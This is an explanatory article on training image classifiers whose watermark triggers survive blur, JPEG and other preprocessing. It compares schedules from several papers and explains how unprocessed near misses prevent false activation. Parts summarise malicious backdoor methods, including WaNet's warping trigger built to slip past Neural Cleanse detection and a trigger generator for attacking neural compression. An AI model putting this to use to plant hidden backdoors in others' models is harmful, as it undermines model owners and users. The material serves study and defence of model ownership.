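$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \varphi}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial t_\varphi(x)}\cdot\frac{\partial t_\varphi(x)}{\partial \varphi}.$$

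The middle factor is a problem for compression, which rounds coefficients. A rounded value stays the same until the coefficient crosses a boundary, then jumps, so the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. The second network therefore gets no usable gradient for making the trigger survive compression.

A common solution is to replace the real operation with a trainable imitation. In *Enhancing Robustness in Post-Processing Watermarking* (2025), which concerns marks hidden in images rather than in classifiers, researchers train the network that embeds the mark against an attack network that distorts the marked images. They found that an earlier attack network, built from convolutional layers, imitated JPEG compression poorly and so did not prepare the mark well for difficult distortions. Replacing it with a transformer made the mark considerably more robust, but the embedding network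 then had to use stronger marks, which left noticeable artifacts. *Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts* (2023) also includes an attack layer in training, so that marks in the images a network produces can survive operations such as noise and compression.

With a fixed trigger, the classifier can train on images that have been through a real codec. But a fixed trigger cannot grow stronger where an operation would erase it, as a learned trigger can, so only the classifier adapts.

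### The training loss

The full loss of Yang and colleagues has four terms:

$$L=L_{\text{pri}}+\alpha L_{\text{wm}}+\beta L_{\text{attk}}+\gamma L_{\text{sim}},\qquad \alpha=\beta=1,\quad \gamma=0.1.$$

Three of them measure classification errors on the three sets:

$$L_{\text{pri}}=\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(f_\theta(x),y),\qquad L_{\text{wm}}=\sum_{x\in D_w}\ell(f_\theta(x),y_t),\qquad L_{\text{attk}}=\sum_{(x,y)\in D_a}\ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

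Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the required label. The loss on an image is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%.

The term for processed copies, $L_{\text{attk}}$, covers images with and without the trigger, so raising $\beta$ puts more weight on both preserving the watermark and avoiding false activation. An owner who cared more about one of these goals would have to weight the two kinds of copy separately or draw a larger share from one set than from the other.

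The formulas add up the losses of individual images, but deep-learning software usually averages them over a batch, the group of images used for one parameter update. Averaging once over a mixed batch preserves the images' relative weights, while averaging within each set and then adding the averages changes them. The table shows the share of the total classification weight that each kind of image would have on CIFAR-10 with $p=0.5$.

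| Kind of image | Images per epoch | Weight if losses are summed | Weight if averaged within each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untriggered, unprocessed | 45,000 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Watermark, unprocessed | 5,000 | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| Untriggered, processed | 22,500 | 30% | 30% |
| Watermark, processed | 2,500 | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The uncertainty mainly affects the unprocessed images, because processed copies have a third of the weight under both readings. With separate averages, one watermark sample would count as much as nine untriggered images, and the watermark's share of the total, including processed copies, would rise from 10% to about 37%. The model would then learn the trigger faster, but its ordinary accuracy might fall somewhat.

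### The similarity term

The remaining term does not look at the predicted class. It works on features, the list of numbers into which the network condenses an image before choosing a class. For $N$ pairs of images, let $d_i$ be the straight-line distance between the features of pair $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the two images have the same label and 0 otherwise. Then

$$L_{\text{sim}}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[s_i\,d_i^2+(1-s_i)\max(m-d_i,\,0)^2\Big],\qquad m=1.$$

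This is a contrastive loss. Training with it pulls images with the same label together and pushes images with different labels apart. At a distance of 0.6, a pair with the same label contributes 0.18 before averaging, and a pair with different labels contributes 0.08. Pairs with different labels contribute nothing once their distance exceeds the margin $m$.

A watermark sample has the target label, whatever the image shows. If the target is "frog", the term pulls a cat image with the trigger towards real frog images and pushes it away from cat images without the trigger. Yang and colleagues intend this to tie the watermark to the features of the target class and to make training faster and steadier.

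They support the first aim with t-SNE plots, which arrange the features of many images on a flat map. With the similarity term, the watermark samples lie closer to ordinary images of the target class, though t-SNE distorts distances, so the plots are only suggestive. For the second aim, they compare training curves and report faster convergence, more stable training and slight gains in both accuracy and watermark success rate. They also credit the term with making the watermark more robust. They measured how leaving out the processed copies affects results under each operation, but they give no such breakdown for the similarity term, so its contribution to surviving blur or compression is plausible but unmeasured.

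Research on stolen models gives better support for tying a watermark to ordinary features. A watermark that relies on separate features may not carry over when a thief extracts a new model using ordinary images. Jia and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with a different loss. Lukas and colleagues describe two groups of images as entangled if the average distance between them is smaller than the average distance within each group. An adjustable temperature controls how much short distances count relative to long ones.

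In tests by Lukas and colleagues, removing Jia's watermark from an ImageNet model lowered the accuracy of the thief's model by about three percentage points, compared with at most two for any other scheme. The watermark survived retraining with the same network design but not transfer learning, in which the thief starts from a network trained for another task. The result provides little evidence about preprocessing, and it does not isolate the effect of entanglement because Jia's scheme also picks two similar classes and places the trigger where it affects the loss most.

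The definition of ComMark's own term doesn't specify how to choose the pairs, which layer supplies the features, or whether to rescale them, and these choices affect how strongly the term acts. The scale matters because the margin is an absolute distance. ResNet-18, the network used for CIFAR-10, ends in 512 features, so two images that differ by 0.05 in each feature are already 1.13 apart, which is beyond the margin. Without rescaling, many pairs with different labels could start outside the margin, and the term would mostly pull images together.

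The choice of pairs also matters, because only about 11% of random pairs from the 50,000 original and watermark images have matching labels, and fewer than 2% combine a watermark image with an original image of the target class.

The similarity term is an average, so its influence also depends on whether the other losses are sums or averages. An untrained ten-class model has a loss of about 2.3 per image. Summed over a batch of 150 images, this is 345, while pairs with different labels can add at most 0.05 after multiplication by $\gamma$. If the three classification terms are averages, they start at about 6.9 in total and approach zero as training succeeds. The similarity term would then have a real influence, at least in the later epochs.

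### Strength of the simulated operations

Yang and colleagues name the ten operations but do not say how strongly each is applied. They report no $\sigma$ for the blur or noise, no rotation angle and no quality setting for WebP. They do not state whether all copies get the same strength or a random value from a range. They cite Lukas and colleagues for their preprocessing tests, but of the ten operations, that study covered only noise, blur and rounding.

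The strength of an operation determines what the model can learn from a processed copy. The model learns little from a barely blurred copy, which still takes up training time. If the blur is strong enough to erase the trigger, the training labels contradict each other. If the random draws reflect the class sizes, the images blurred in one epoch include about 225 cats without the trigger and 25 that had it. If the two groups have become indistinguishable, the model can do no better than give "cat" a probability of 90% and the target label 10%, so it will classify both groups as cats. The watermark fails under that operation, but the model does not learn to treat strong blur as the trigger.

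The useful range lies between these extremes and differs by operation. The missing settings also make the success rates harder to interpret. If the test images went through the same blur as the training copies, a high rate shows that the model learned to handle that blur, but a thief can choose a stronger one. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to look in the public code repository that Yang and colleagues cite for the strengths of the operations, the value of $p$ and how the software combines the losses.

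## Other ways to include image operations in training

Yang and colleagues divide the sampled images evenly among ten operations. An owner could instead pick one of the ten at random for each image, with equal probability. With 2,500 watermark samples, each operation would get 250 on average, give or take about 15, and this variation should make little difference to the model. With only 250 samples, each would get 25 on average, give or take about 5, so an even split is more useful when samples are scarce.

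Random draws are more flexible, however, because they can also set the strength of an operation, such as the distance of a shift, and combine several operations on one image.

### One random setting per image

Li and colleagues used random draws in their 2020 study, the one in which a flip disabled a square in the corner of the image. They wanted a trigger that works after any transformation within a chosen range. Let $A_r$ be a transformation with settings $r$, $D_w$ the training images with the trigger, and $D_p$ the rest. The training problem is then

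$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_r\Big[\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in A_r(D_w)\,\cup\, D_p}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner average is the usual training loss, except that every image with the trigger has gone through $A_r$. The outer average runs over all possible settings.

Computing the outer average exactly would take far too long. In the experiment, $A_r$ optionally flipped the image left to right, then shrank it by up to four pixels and padded it with black at random. An image shrunk by $s$ pixels fits into its old frame in $(s+1)^2$ positions, so shrinking by zero to four pixels gives $1+4+9+16+25=55$ variants, and the flip doubles this to 110. The solid square was on 12,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so one epoch with every variant would include 1,375,000 images with the trigger. The researchers instead drew one setting for each of the 12,500 images, relying on the many draws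 to average out.

The 2020 paper does not make clear whether an image keeps the same setting throughout training. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of the paper, describes one draw per image "in each time", which suggests a new draw whenever the image is used. If so, an image could go through up to 164 settings over VGG-19's 164 training epochs.

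Under either reading, the transformed image replaces the original, so the epoch stays the same size. Training takes less time than with Yang and colleagues' method, which adds copies, but fewer images keep the trigger in its original form. If all five shrinking sizes and both flip settings are equally likely, only one image in ten is neither shrunk nor flipped.

The table shows success rates on VGG-19, first with ordinary training and then with random transformations.

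| Operation on test images | Solid square | Faint square | Symmetrical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.9% | 95.6% → 86.0% |
| Left-right flip | 1.1% → 100% | 0.9% → 99.9% | 95.7% → 86.3% |
| Shrink by 2 pixels, pad at random | 22.7% → 100% | 40.8% → 100% | 67.1% → 97.2% |
| Shrink by 4 pixels, pad at random | 1.6% → 100% | 1.8% → 98.7% | 3.7% → 90.9% |

For these tests, the researchers also transformed the untriggered training images so that black padding could not itself become a trigger. They do not report ordinary accuracy for the models trained this way, so we don't know whether the improvement reduced it.

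They also traced which internal channels contributed most to each model's predictions on 100 test images. The ordinarily trained model used much the same channels for an image with a transformed square as for one without the square. The model trained with random transformations used much the same channels for a transformed square as for a square in its usual place, so it had apparently learned to treat both as the same trigger.

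The benefit extended somewhat beyond flips and shrinking. The researchers printed some CIFAR-10 test images with the square and photographed them from near and far. They also photographed other subjects with the square. In all the photographs they show, the model trained with random transformations predicted the target label, "deer", while the ordinary model predicted the true label. A camera also changes colour and sharpness, which this training did not simulate. But the researchers show only a few photographs, all with the square, so the model might have falsely labelled some of them "deer" even without it.

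### The trained range and the number of images

The trigger persisted only up to roughly the strongest shrinking simulated in training. When Li and colleagues tested models trained with shrinking of up to four pixels, success rates stayed very high up to that limit and fell sharply beyond it. In a second test, they kept the test shrinking at four pixels and varied the maximum used in training. As that maximum rose towards four, the success rate climbed from zero to almost 100%.

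The drop is partly due to changes in the square's position and size. If an image shrinks by six pixels, it can be placed in the frame in 49 ways, and 24 of them put the square farther from its corner than it ever was in training. The square also becomes smaller than any the model trained on.

An owner therefore has to simulate an operation up to the strength at which a thief would lose too much ordinary accuracy. Shrinking images by four pixels lowered the ordinarily trained VGG-19 model's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. But a model that also trains on shrunken images without the trigger will probably classify them better, so a thief who copies it could shrink images more before losing too much accuracy.

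Widening the range can also weaken a watermark on unprocessed images. Random transformations lowered the symmetrical pattern's success rate on these images from 95.6% to 86.0%, and the rate kept falling as the researchers raised the maximum shrinkage. The success rates of the two squares barely changed. The researchers attribute this to a more varied trigger needing more training images, and the symmetrical pattern had the fewest. It appeared on 1,250 images, a quarter of the 5,000 deer images and a tenth as many as the solid square.

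The number of images per variant makes this plausible. The symmetrical pattern looks the same when flipped, so it has 55 variants, with about 23 images for each. The solid square has 110 variants, with about 114 images for each. Raising the maximum shrinkage to six pixels would give the symmetrical pattern 140 variants, with only nine images for each.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of images. The pattern was much fainter than the solid square, and it appeared only on real deer, which the model could learn to label correctly without using the trigger. The network also mattered, since the pattern's success rate fell only from 98.7% to 96.4% on ResNet-34. A cleaner test would have varied the number of images for a single trigger.

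### A processing layer between two networks

When a network learns the trigger, or learns to hide a mark in images, researchers insert the image operation as a layer between the network that adds the mark and the network that reads it. Training then has to backpropagate errors through the operation.

*Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts* describes such a pipeline for networks that produce images, for example by restyling a picture. One network adds an invisible mark, a small picture or logo, to each output, and an attack layer distorts the marked image. An extraction network is trained to recover the mark from the distorted image and to return random noise for unmarked images.

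The attack layer uses random settings to add noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, resize the 256-pixel images to between 128 and 512 pixels across and then back, compress them as JPEG at a quality between 50 and 90, and flip them horizontally or vertically. The researchers counted a mark as recovered only if it was nearly error-free. Across two tasks and four marks, they recovered 94.67% to 99.60% of marks after the strongest noise, 93.73% to 99.40% after JPEG at quality 50, and at least 98.8% after flips. Shrinking to 128 pixels was the hardest test, with recovery rates from 78.20% to 99.20%.

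These test settings all lie within the range used in training, so the results don't cover stronger distortions. Li and colleagues found a sharp drop beyond four pixels, which is a reason not to extrapolate. The researchers say they used only four operations because their computing power was limited, and they do not claim the mark would survive attacks they did not foresee.

### Getting a gradient through JPEG

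Training can pass the error back through noise, resizing, flips and most steps of JPEG. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) explains that JPEG's colour conversion and its transform of blocks into coefficients are both matrix multiplications, which have ordinary derivatives. Rounding is the only step that blocks the error, because its derivative is zero.

The network that adds the mark then learns only to keep the image close to the original, and the easiest way to do that is to add nothing.

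Researchers avoid this problem by replacing the rounding, or only its derivative, during training. The table shows what several methods do to a coefficient of 26 when the step size is 10. The last column gives the slope that training uses to trace the error back.

| Method | Output for 26 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | 30 | 0 |
| Added uniform noise | Random, between 21 and 31 | 1 |
| Cubic curve | 29.36 | 0.48 |
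| Straight-through estimator | 30 | 1 |

Uniform noise imitates the size of the rounding error. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) attributes this method to Ballé and colleagues, who add a random number of up to half a step in either direction. The cubic curve, which Shin and Song proposed in 2017, stays close to real rounding but slopes between the steps. If $z$ is the coefficient divided by the step size and $\lfloor z\rceil$ the nearest whole number, the curve is

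$$\lfloor z\rceil+\big(z-\lfloor z\rceil\big)^3 .$$

Its error is at most 0.125 of a step, as *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) notes, and is largest halfway between two whole numbers.

Even a small approximation error can affect what the network that reads the mark learns. The cubic curve turns 26 into 29.36 and 27 into 29.73, while real JPEG turns both into 30. In training, the two networks could therefore learn a code that depends on the difference between 29.36 and 29.73, which real compression would erase. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) raises the same concern about neural compression, where a decoder might learn to invert the smooth approximation. It keeps real rounding in the forward calculation and replaces only the derivative. The network that reads the result then trains on properly rounded values,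 and its own gradient needs no approximation.

The straight-through estimator does this in the simplest way, by treating rounding as if it had a slope of 1. *JPEG-Inspired Cloud-Edge Holography* (2025) applies it to JPEG's coefficients. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) justifies this slope as an average. For example, suppose a random number between −5 and 5 is added to a coefficient of 26 and the sum is rounded to the nearest ten. The result is 20 in 40% of cases and 30 in the other 60%, so the average is 26. The average equals the starting value for every other coefficient too, so on average the output rises as fast as the input. For any single coefficient, the slope is still wrong, because a small change usually has no effect and occasionally causes a jump of a full step.

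### Alternating real and simulated compression

Another solution is to switch between real and simulated JPEG during training. *MBRS* (Jia, Fang and Zhang, 2021) does this to train one network that hides a message in an image and another that reads it back. (This Jia is not the one who developed the entangled watermark.) For each small batch of images, training randomly applies real JPEG, simulated JPEG or no compression.

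The simulation crudely approximates JPEG by keeping only the coarsest 25 of the 64 brightness coefficients in each block and nine of the 64 in each colour channel. It sets the others to zero by multiplication, so the error can pass back to the hiding network. Batches with real JPEG train the reading network on actual compressed files, and uncompressed batches preserve its ability to read untouched images.

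During a batch with real JPEG, the hiding network gets a gradient only for image quality, which could make it weaken the message. The researchers argue that momentum prevents this. Their optimizer, Adam, bases each update on a running average of recent gradients. With its default settings, a gradient from a simulated batch still has 90% of its initial weight one batch later and 59% five batches later, so it continues to train the network to keep the message readable through a few batches with real JPEG.

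Jia and colleagues trained their system on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. In tests on 5,000 photographs from another collection, fewer than 0.01% of the message bits were wrong after JPEG compression at quality 50. They also compared their approach with two older ones. The first trained only on simulated JPEG, which let the networks adapt to the simulation's flaws. The second trained both networks without compression, then retrained only the reading network on real JPEG, so the hiding network never learned what compression destroys. Adding simulated JPEG to its first stage still gave poor results. The researchers conclude that optimizing each stage separately does not give the best overall solution.

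### Learning the trigger first, then the response

*Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses separate stages anyway. It attacks a neural network that compresses images, so that the network produces a huge file or a ruined picture when the trigger is present. A second network, the trigger generator, adapts the trigger to each image.

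The researchers found that blur, noise and JPEG greatly weakened the attack. Processing the images throughout training to counter this could make training unstable, and JPEG could cut off the generator's gradient. They therefore trained the generator and the compression network's encoder together on unprocessed images, then froze the generator and trained only the encoder further. In this second stage, each image with the trigger went through a randomly chosen operation at a random strength, or through none. The trigger was fixed by then, so real JPEG caused no difficulty, as in the scheme of Yang and colleagues.

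A frozen trigger cannot adapt to an operation, so the researchers made it more robust in advance. They added a test signal to 64 medium frequencies, applied blur, noise and JPEG compression, and measured how much each frequency changed. The generator then used the 16 that changed least and put the most strength into the most robust of them.

The table shows the average file size, in bits per pixel, of images with the trigger for one compression network. Larger files mean a more successful attack. The improved version uses both the sturdier frequencies and the second training stage, so the figures do not show the effect of each one alone.

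| Operation | Original attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.21 | 6.07 |
| Blur, $\sigma=0.5$ | 3.12 | 5.51 |
| Noise, $\sigma=0.1$ | 4.07 | 6.32 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.80 | 2.53 |

JPEG remained the weak point, and in some JPEG tests on other networks a plain visible patch did better than the researchers' own trigger. This is largely because the patch changed pixels about 14 times as much, a difference of 23 decibels by the researchers' measure of image quality.

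### Encoders and embedding services

Work from 2025 and 2026 concerns models that return an embedding, a list of numbers describing an image, instead of a class. It either uses random operations differently or does not train on them.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *RandMark*, have the owner randomise the ownership test. The owner selects 1,000 secret images and assigns each a random 32-bit message. A small network works the message into the image, the protected model turns the result into an embedding, and another small network reads the message from it. Training uses $K$ copies of each secret image, each with different Gaussian noise. If $f$ is the original model, $\tilde f$ the watermarked one, $m$ the message and $m'_j$ the message read from copy $j$, the loss for an image $x$ is

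$$L=\lVert f(x)-\tilde f(x)\rVert_2+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert m-m'_j\rVert_2 .$$

The first term keeps the embeddings close to the original ones, and the second rewards messages that stay readable despite the noise. For the ownership test, the owner again creates $K$ noisy copies of each image and counts the image as a match if, on average, at most five of the 32 bits are wrong. If every bit read from an unrelated model were a coin toss, a single reading would have about a 0.006% chance of passing.

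On DINOv2, a widely used image model, 87% of the secret images still matched after further training for classification and 75% after further training for segmentation, which labels every pixel. All of them matched after Chistyakova and Pautov removed 40% of the model's weights. None matched on two unrelated models. These tests changed the model but not the queries, so they do not show that the watermark survives a server that blurs or compresses images. Training on noisy copies might help against added noise, but the researchers did not test a suspect who adds more noise. The method also needs the full embedding, so it does not work on a service that returns only class labels.

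*Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) deals with rotation, scaling and shifts of embeddings rather than images. A thief can rotate all embeddings in the same way before returning them to customers. This preserves the distances between embeddings, so customers can still use them after adjusting their own software, but it removes a watermark that depends on specific values.

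Their test requires no trigger and no special training. The owner sends the same inputs to both models and looks for the scale $\alpha$, rotation $R$ and shift $d$ that best align the suspect's embeddings $p_i$ with the owner's embeddings $q_i$:

$$\min_{\alpha,R,d}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \alpha R\,p_i+d-q_i\rVert_2^2 .$$

A small remaining distance suggests a copy. Zhang and colleagues judge whether it is small by comparing it with the distances from the suspect's aligned embeddings to those of three other models. Three is a small sample for the statistical test, which checks whether the suspect's distance differs from the average of the other three. If those three happen to be nearly equal, an innocent model could fail the test too.

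Alignment works because rotation, scaling and shifting lose no information, so the owner can undo them without having planned for them. Blur and compression do lose information, and a class label cannot be aligned. For a classifier behind such a service, training is still the practical way to prepare for preprocessing.

The table compares the training schedules.

| Schedule | What training draws | What an epoch contains | Main cost |
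|---|---|---|---|
| Even split (Yang and colleagues) | Half the images, with one operation each | All originals plus processed copies | 50% more images |
| Random settings (Li and colleagues) | One combination of settings per image | The same number of images, transformed in place | More images with the trigger for a wider range |
| Attack layer (*Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts*) | Random strengths for four operations | Distorted marked images and unmarked images | Extra networks and a gradient through each operation |
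| Alternating batches (Jia and colleagues) | Real, simulated or no JPEG for each batch | A mixture of all three | A usable imitation of JPEG |
| Two stages (Yu and colleagues) | An operation and its strength, in the second stage only | First unprocessed, then processed images with the trigger | Further training, with a trigger that can no longer adapt |
| Repeated noise (Chistyakova and Pautov) | $K$ noise patterns per secret image | $K$ noisy copies of each secret image | $K$ calculations per secret image, in training and testing |

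## Why images without the trigger are processed too

Blurring watermark samples during training teaches the model to recognise a blurred trigger. But in Yang and colleagues' schedule, nine tenths of the blurred copies are of ordinary images, which have no trigger. They include these copies to prevent false activation, which they give, along with persistence, as a reason for simulating preprocessing.

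### How an operation becomes a second trigger

Suppose an owner blurred only the watermark samples. The training data would then cover three of the four possible kinds of image:

| | Not blurred | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | True class | No examples |
| With the trigger | Target label | Target label |

A model could fit these labels equally well by giving the target label only to images with the trigger, or by giving it to any image that has the trigger or is blurred. These rules differ only on blurred images without the trigger, and the training data has none, so the training loss is the same for both. The model will tend to learn whichever rule is easier. Blur can be easier to learn than the trigger because it affects the whole image, while the trigger may cover only a few pixels, and the blur makes them fainter. Blur would then be a second trigger that the owner didn't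 choose and customers' cameras can produce by accident.

If the blur is strong enough to erase the trigger, only the rule that includes blur fits the labels. The model would be trained on blurred images of cats, dogs and ships with no visible trigger, all with the target label.

When the owner blurs images both with and without the trigger, blur alone doesn't help the model predict the target label. On CIFAR-10, each epoch includes 2,250 blurred images without the trigger and 250 with it. About a tenth of the 2,250 already belong to the target class, so roughly 225 + 250 = 475 of the 2,500 blurred images have the target label. That is 19%, the same share as among the unprocessed images (9,500 of 50,000). If the owner blurred only watermark samples, all the blurred images would have the target label.

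The two shares match because the owner processes the same proportion of both kinds of image. Let $w$ be the share of training images with the trigger and $C$ the number of equally common classes. If the owner applies operation $A$ to a share $p_w$ of the watermark samples and a share $p_u$ of the others, then

$$\Pr(\text{target label}\mid A)=\frac{w\,p_w+(1-w)\,p_u/C}{w\,p_w+(1-w)\,p_u}.$$

When $p_w=p_u$, they cancel, leaving $w+(1-w)/C$, the overall share of training images with the target label. The table shows what happens on CIFAR-10 if the owner keeps the 250 blurred watermark samples and changes only the number of other blurred images.

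| Blurred images without the trigger | Share of all blurred images with the target label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 250 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 2,250 | 19% |
| 4,500 | 15% |

In the last row, blur has become weak evidence against the target label, which might make the watermark slightly less persistent under blur.

An owner might need fewer than 2,250 processed images without the trigger. If the model assigns a blurred cat a 90% probability of being the target label and a 1% probability of being "cat", its loss on that image is 4.6, more than 40 times the loss when it gives "cat" 90%. Even a few such images therefore heavily penalise treating blur as a trigger. But the images have to cover every operation, since blurred cats do not stop a model from treating compression as a trigger. The even split ensures this by giving each operation images with and without the trigger.

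### Black edges as a possible trigger

The training formula of Li and colleagues shrinks and pads only the images with the trigger. As they explain in an appendix, a high success rate on shrunken test images could then mean either that the model recognised the small square in its new position or that it responded to the black edges. They therefore departed from the formula when they measured how well the trigger survived, and transformed the ordinary training images too.

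The black edges would have been much more conspicuous than the square. Shrinking a CIFAR-10 image by one pixel leaves 63 black pixels and shrinking it by four leaves 240, while the square has nine. If every whole number of pixels from zero to four was equally likely, about 10,000 of the 12,500 images with the square would have had black edges, all of them labeled "deer".

The danger may have been smaller than these numbers suggest. The researchers' standard training randomly shifted images by padding each one by four pixels and then cropping it. If that padding was black, as it usually is, nearly all ordinary training images had a black strip along one side or two adjacent sides. Only shrinking can put black strips on opposite sides, so the model would have had to learn that more specific pattern. Li and colleagues report no results for a model trained without the precaution, so we don't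 know whether black edges would have activated the backdoor. They mention the precaution only for the tests on transformed images, so the model that labelled photographs of printed images "deer" may have been trained without it.

### Sunglasses, eyeglasses and bandanas

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) measured false activation with and without similar examples in training. They studied face recognition with real objects as triggers. Ten volunteers posed for 3,205 photographs, most of them with one of seven objects, such as a particular pair of sunglasses or a bandana. The researchers trained models to identify the ten people but to name one chosen person whenever the trigger object appeared.

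They then photographed the volunteers with 26 other accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and counted how often each one activated the backdoor. They also tested 15 other pairs of sunglasses. Many different accessories activated the bandana backdoor, especially hats and headbands. The sunglasses backdoor was much more specific, which the researchers attributed to the fact that three of the ten volunteers happened to wear eyeglasses in their ordinary photographs.

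| Trigger | Similar objects with correct labels in training | False activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Eyeglasses on three people | 20% on average for the 26 accessories; zero for 14 of the 15 other sunglasses |
| Sunglasses | None | Over 50% on average for the 26 accessories; 100% for all 15 other sunglasses |
| Bandana | None | Over 50% for more than half of the 26 accessories |
| Bandana | Five other bandanas | Much lower, but not zero |

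To produce the second row, the researchers removed the three people who wore eyeglasses and retrained the models. This also reduced the number of classes from ten to seven and shrank the training set, so the eyeglasses were not the only thing that changed. But having fewer classes only raises the rate of random matches from 10% to about 14%, which cannot explain a jump from zero to 100%.

When the training data had no correctly labeled images of people in eyeglasses, anything over the eyes reliably indicated the target label. Adding such images for three people was enough to break that connection for the other people too, and the model also stopped treating most other sunglasses as the trigger. This suggests that near misses can be useful without covering every class, although covering all of them is safer.

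The last row shows a deliberate version of the same remedy, which Wenger and colleagues call false positive training. They photographed their subjects in five other bandanas, added the pictures to the training data with the correct names, and retrained. They don't report a success rate for the original bandana after retraining, so any loss of persistence is unknown.

### When the trigger is too faint

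Clip-on earrings caused a different kind of false activation. When a quarter of the training images contained earrings as the trigger, a DenseNet model identified only 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 100% for a model without a backdoor. The model gave many of the misclassified people the target label even though they wore no earrings.

Wenger and colleagues attribute this to the position of the earrings. Face recognition relies on the middle of the face, and earrings hang at its edge. The model was trained to give the target label to many photographs but could make little use of the earrings, so it tied the label to facial features that happened to appear in those photographs. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the centre of the face, accuracy rose to 93% and the success rate rose from about 85% to 100%.

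Strong preprocessing can put an image classifier in a similar position by removing almost all of the trigger. Correct labels still outnumber target labels among the blurred cats, which should keep the model predicting "cat", but that majority may not be enough. In the earring experiment, correct labels outnumbered target labels three to one, and the model still gave the target label to ordinary photographs. It had only about 430 ordinary photographs to learn from, so it could easily have learned chance details. CIFAR-10 has far more images and a smaller share of watermark samples, which should reduce the problem. Still, processing both kinds of image doesn't justify simulating operations strong enough to erase the trigger.

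### Near misses for a warping trigger

Photographs of people wearing eyeglasses were useful because the eyeglasses resembled the trigger and the photographs were correctly labeled. Correctly labeled photographs of bare faces don't teach the model to distinguish the trigger from things that resemble it. In simulated preprocessing, blurred images without the trigger serve the same purpose as the eyeglasses photographs, because they differ from blurred images with the trigger only in what remains of the trigger.

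In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) built near misses into the training of a malicious backdoor. Their trigger is a slight, smooth warp of the whole image. They drew random shifts for a four-by-four grid of points and interpolated between them to get a warping field $M$, which specifies how far to shift each pixel. The warped image $W(x,M)$ looks almost identical to the original. They avoided plain rotation, scaling and shifting because ordinary photographs already vary in those ways.

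For every training image $x$ with true label $y$, the procedure makes one random choice:

$$(x,y)\mapsto\begin{cases}(x,\;y) & \text{with probability } 0.7,\\ (W(x,M),\;y_t) & \text{with probability } 0.1,\\ (W(x,M+R),\;y) & \text{with probability } 0.2.\end{cases}$$

Here $y_t$ is the target label and $R$ is a fresh set of random shifts. Nguyen and Tran call the last case noise mode, although the noise moves pixels rather than changing their colours. Training includes two near misses for every image with the real trigger, while the schedule of Yang and colleagues includes nine for every processed watermark sample.

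| Dataset | Ordinary images classified correctly | Images with the trigger given the target label | Randomly warped images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA (faces) | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

The last column puts an upper limit on false activation. On CIFAR-10, the model misclassified 6.45% of randomly warped images, so it cannot have wrongly given the target label to more than that share. It misclassified 5.85% of unwarped images, so random warping added only 0.6 percentage points of error. The result was stable across eight models, each trained with a different warp as its trigger.

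The comparison with models trained without noise mode is less direct. Those models had similar accuracy and success rates, but the researchers do not report how they classified randomly warped images. Instead, they used Neural Cleanse, a detection method that searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign any image to a given class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. For a CIFAR-10 model trained without noise mode, a few scattered points were enough to produce the target label, "airplane". With noise mode, the pattern had to be about as large as for a model without a backdoor. The researchers found the same difference on handwritten digits and traffic signs.

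They conclude that, without near misses, the model had learned small pixel-level traces of warping instead of the particular warp. Those traces probably come from the slight blur that interpolation adds to any warped image. This is the second-trigger problem again. Every warped image in training had the target label, so any sign of warping was enough to predict it. The ablation shows that this unintended clue existed, but does not measure how often it would cause false activation in practice.

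According to the formula, the near misses were also all rough warps, because $R$ shifts each pixel independently, while $M$ is smooth. A model could therefore pass by rejecting rough warps and still respond to a smooth warp other than $M$, such as the distortion of a camera lens.

In one small test under real conditions, Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 ordinary images and 50 images with the trigger on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the ordinary images correctly, so at most one of them can have caused false activation. It gave the target label to 96% of the images with the trigger.

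### Triggers that were never in the training data

To choose a good near miss, the owner needs some idea of what else might activate the watermark. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lilith* that the range can be wide. They trained CIFAR-10 models with a single trigger on 1% of the images, then tested triggers absent from the training data. They made these by changing the parameters that define the original trigger, usually within a limited set of directions.

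| Triggers in the test | Share of images given the target label |
|---|---|
| The one used in training | 99.5% |
| New ones from a trained generator | 97.1% |
| Random ones, kept only if they produced similar features | 93.5% |
| Random ones along the same directions, unfiltered | 75.0% |
| Random ones along other directions | 10.1% |

The paper describes the last figure as near chance, but it excludes images of the target class from its definition of the success rate, so a trigger with no effect should score close to zero. Either the test included the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, or these triggers also had a small effect.

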